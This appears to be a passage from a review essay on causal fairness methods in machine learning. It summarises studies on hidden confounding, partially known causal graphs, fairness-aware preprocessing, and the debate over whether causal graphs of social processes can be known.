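In real data on American law students, unfairness rose quickly as p_max increased from zero, then only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar curve. Kilbertus and colleagues report that two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without, were less fair at every level of confounding. But they measured the unfairness of those two by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by how much they would change with race. An ordinary predictor could therefore be rated less fair just because it was more accurate.

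The confounding in these tests is also fairly harmless, because it connects the scores to each other but not to race. In a purely linear model, regression would still correctly estimate the total effect of race on each score, however strong the correlation, and the measured unfairness would be zero. The unfairness in the test results must therefore come from the models' nonlinear terms and from regularization.

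Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel allow for hidden confounders of the sensitive attribute itself in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023). In their example, a model predicts prison sentences, and the data on defendants may lack housing, family background and birthplace. They start from the standard fairness model and calculate the largest and smallest direct, indirect and spurious effects that hidden confounding of limited strength could produce.

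The sensitivity parameter Γ, which is at least 1, limits how much more or less common a hidden characteristic can be in one group than in the whole population, among people with the same recorded confounders. At Γ = 1, the characteristic is equally common in both, so there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, for a group that makes up half the population, it can be at most a third more or less common.

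In the worked example, the indirect effect of gender is 0.06. Suppose that gender and use of the word have a hidden common cause, with Γ = 2. The share of people who would use the word could then be anywhere from 70% to 85% if everyone were a man, instead of 80%, and from 15% to 30% if everyone were a woman, instead of 20%. These shares differ by 40 to 70 percentage points, and the word raises the label rate by 0.10, so the indirect effect would still be positive, between 0.04 and 0.07.

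Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case for each effect below a threshold that the developer chooses. The table shows the range of possible effects on simulated data with hidden confounding of the direct effect:

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
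| Constraint that assumes no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

The simpler constraint achieved most of the reduction in the indirect effect. The worst-case constraint mainly improved the direct effect, which varied widely under the simpler constraint (standard deviation 0.05 over five runs). On a real survey of American prisoners, the unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case version predicted similar sentences for both. The true effects in the survey data are unknown, so this comparison cannot confirm that the worst-case version's predictions are fair. The guarantee also holds only if Γ is large enough, which is again a matter of judgement.

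### Training and auditing with a partly known graph

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*). Causal discovery software narrows the choice by checking which variables become unrelated once others are known, but it usually cannot determine the direction of every arrow.

*A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) handles links of unknown direction by trying every adjustment they allow. If there are no hidden variables, the direct causes of the sensitive attribute satisfy the backdoor criterion, so the method only needs to list the possible sets of direct causes. Suppose the software links disability to both income and exercise, without a direction, and finds no direct link between income and exercise. The direct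 cause of disability could be income, exercise or neither. It can't be both, because disability would then be a common effect of two variables with no direct link, and the software would have used the resulting pattern in the data to direct the arrows. The method estimates the effect of disability on the predictions three times, adjusting for income, for exercise and for neither, and penalises the largest estimate during training.

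On simulated data with ten variables, the results were:

| Predictor | Prediction error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every variable | 0.576 | 0.195 |
| Leaves out the sensitive attribute | 0.587 | 0.150 |
| Uses only variables that the attribute definitely does not influence | 0.747 | 0.128 |
| Penalises the largest estimated effect | 0.623 | 0.119 |

The penalty's main advantage over the cautious third predictor is accuracy, since the difference in unfairness is small compared with the variation between simulations. The penalty's weak point is its list of possible adjustment sets. If the correct set is missing, the largest effect on the list may be smaller than the real one. When the software had only the data, the sets it found had an average precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.27. Supplying half of the true arrows raised these to 0.74 and 0.40.

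Li, Liu and colleagues also used three real datasets, but they drew a graph at random from those the software returned as possible and treated it as the truth, so these tests are partly simulated too. In two of the datasets, the attribute was race or sex, which no other recorded variable can cause, so there was nothing to adjust for. In the third, a set of student records from the Open University, the attribute was disability. Unfairness was 0.088 with every variable, 0.031 without disability, and 0.024 with the penalty, so leaving out disability achieved most of the improvement.

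Another option is to draw a coarser graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) groups variables into clusters and looks for arrows between the clusters, assuming that the grouping does not create a cycle. In simulations that broke this assumption, the method still performed about as well as competing methods. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes work that weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data. Such weighting would not help the lender, whose two graphs fit equally well.

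Valério and colleagues report results across many possible causal graphs instead of choosing one. They resample the data 100 times, run causal discovery on each sample, and measure in each resulting graph how often a classifier's decisions would change with the attribute. In a simulation with three variables, the average variance of a logistic regression's scores across graphs was 0.0126 with no prior knowledge, and 0.0006 when they specified that the attribute came before the other two variables. Forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one of those variables reduced the variance to 0.0001 and also lowered the measured unfairness. An auditor who makes such an assumption will get a result that looks more favourable and more certain, even if the assumption is false.

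Sometimes the missing variable is a legitimate reason for a decision. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a university that awards scholarships by predicting academic success. Richer students can afford more test preparation, so the university may decide that test scores must not count. But scores also reflect resilience, an unrecorded trait that predicts success.

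LatentPre changes the data before training and requires every person's sensitive attribute. It removes the influence of the sensitive attribute and the forbidden features on the label. It then adds an invented variable that influences the label and some of the forbidden features but is independent of the sensitive attribute. LatentPre alternates between estimating this variable for each person and estimating its effects.

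To test LatentPre, Zheng and colleagues deleted useful columns from three real datasets. The method reduced discrimination by 75% on Adult, 50% on COMPAS and 83% on Census-KDD, another set of census records, and lowered AUC by 0.4%, 0.3% and 2.6% respectively. The researchers attribute the fairness to removing the forbidden influences and the preserved accuracy to the invented variable. Calling that variable "resilience" is an interpretation, and the data cannot confirm the assumption that it is independent of family wealth.

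### What causal knowledge is worth

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare five methods that use increasing amounts of causal knowledge. They simulated patients and predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. In their graph, a patient's age group affects readmission in three ways: directly, through laboratory results, and through type of insurance. They count only the laboratory path as legitimate. Each hospital's measurements also contain artefacts, but these artefacts do not affect readmission.

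| Method | What it knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Nothing about causes | Uses age, laboratory results, insurance and artefacts |
| Privacy noise | Nothing about causes | Adds random noise to all of these |
| Fairness penalty | Age is the sensitive attribute | Drops age and penalises gaps in average predictions |
| Partial causal method | Insurance is also a proxy, and hospitals differ | Trains on varied hospitals and on copies of records with altered insurance |
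| Full causal method | The whole graph | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital |

The full causal method scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but the partial causal method did best on a hospital left out of training. The fairness penalty reduced accuracy because it weakened the legitimate laboratory path as well as the insurance path.

Some of these wins were certain in advance. The fairness score measured how much predictions changed with insurance, and the explainability score measured how far they depended on laboratory results and the hospital, so a method that uses only those two inputs gets a perfect score on both. That method was also the only one that received the hospital as an input, which may explain its accuracy. The partial method trained on four extra simulated hospitals. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and that they tried only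 one set of coefficients. The loss of accuracy under the fairness penalty is more instructive, because a developer could expect it wherever a legitimate path and an unfair one run in parallel.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tests what happens when an auditor's causal knowledge is wrong. KAISEN is an audit tool for clinical risk models, and part of it diagnoses why a model treats a group differently. The researchers ran three simulations of patients for each of 16 diseases. In some runs, they distorted features that act as proxies for disadvantage, so that the model misjudged the group. In others, they put errors into the diagnoses of uninsured patients. To tell these two problems apart, the tool replaces the group's proxy features with values from a better-off group and measures how much the predictions change. It also compares the model's errors inside and outside the group.

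With the right list of proxies, the tool gave the correct answer in all 144 cases. When the researchers supplied unrelated features instead, it identified none of the 48 distorted models. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the problem to the diagnoses in the other 12, with no warning that anything was wrong. When both the model and the diagnoses were at fault, it identified the model in 21 runs and the diagnoses in 27, because it can return only one answer.

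Roy and colleagues conclude that auditors should choose and justify their proxies before the audit and publish the list with the result. The perfect score also depended on comparing each case with a matched simulation that contained no injected disparity, and a real hospital would not have such a simulation.

### Can anyone know the graph of a social process?

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) explain why causal graphs for social questions are so uncertain. Important causes are missing from the data, and people disagree about the direction of arrows and the meaning of variables. For example, education may be a legitimate qualification in one account and a sign of accumulated disadvantage in another. When the researchers ran three causal discovery procedures on the Adult data, paths that matter for fairness were present, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure.

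Defenders of causal methods reply that other methods rely on similar assumptions without stating them. Binkyte and colleagues write that methods that learn from varied data instead of an explicit graph are "not assumption-free". If every hospital in the training data has the same confounding, such a method may treat the confounding as a stable fact. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested eight common practices and found equivalent causal graphs that lead to different fairness outcomes. It also reports that auditors who omit causal graphs underestimate fairness violations.

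I find the reply convincing when someone wants to explain a gap or predict the result of a new policy, because both require causal assumptions. It is weaker against methods that guarantee only something measurable. With a sample of people whose gender is known, a developer can check without a graph whether selection rates are equal or whether accuracy held up after a real shift. The reply also doesn't make any particular graph more credible, although writing an assumption down makes it easier for critics to correct.

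Zanna and colleagues take a middle position. They would keep causal analysis but limit each claim to what the evidence supports, and they accept "undetermined" as a legitimate finding. They propose a "Causal Card" that lists the assumptions and omissions behind a claim and records whether it holds under other defensible graphs. The lender's card would list an effect of 0.10 if poor health leads to unemployment and 0.34 if unemployment leads to poor health, with a note that the available data cannot show which is correct. Zanna and colleagues present their own card, for the Adult data, as a demonstration rather than a validated audit, so it is not yet known whether organisations would act more cautiously after reading one.
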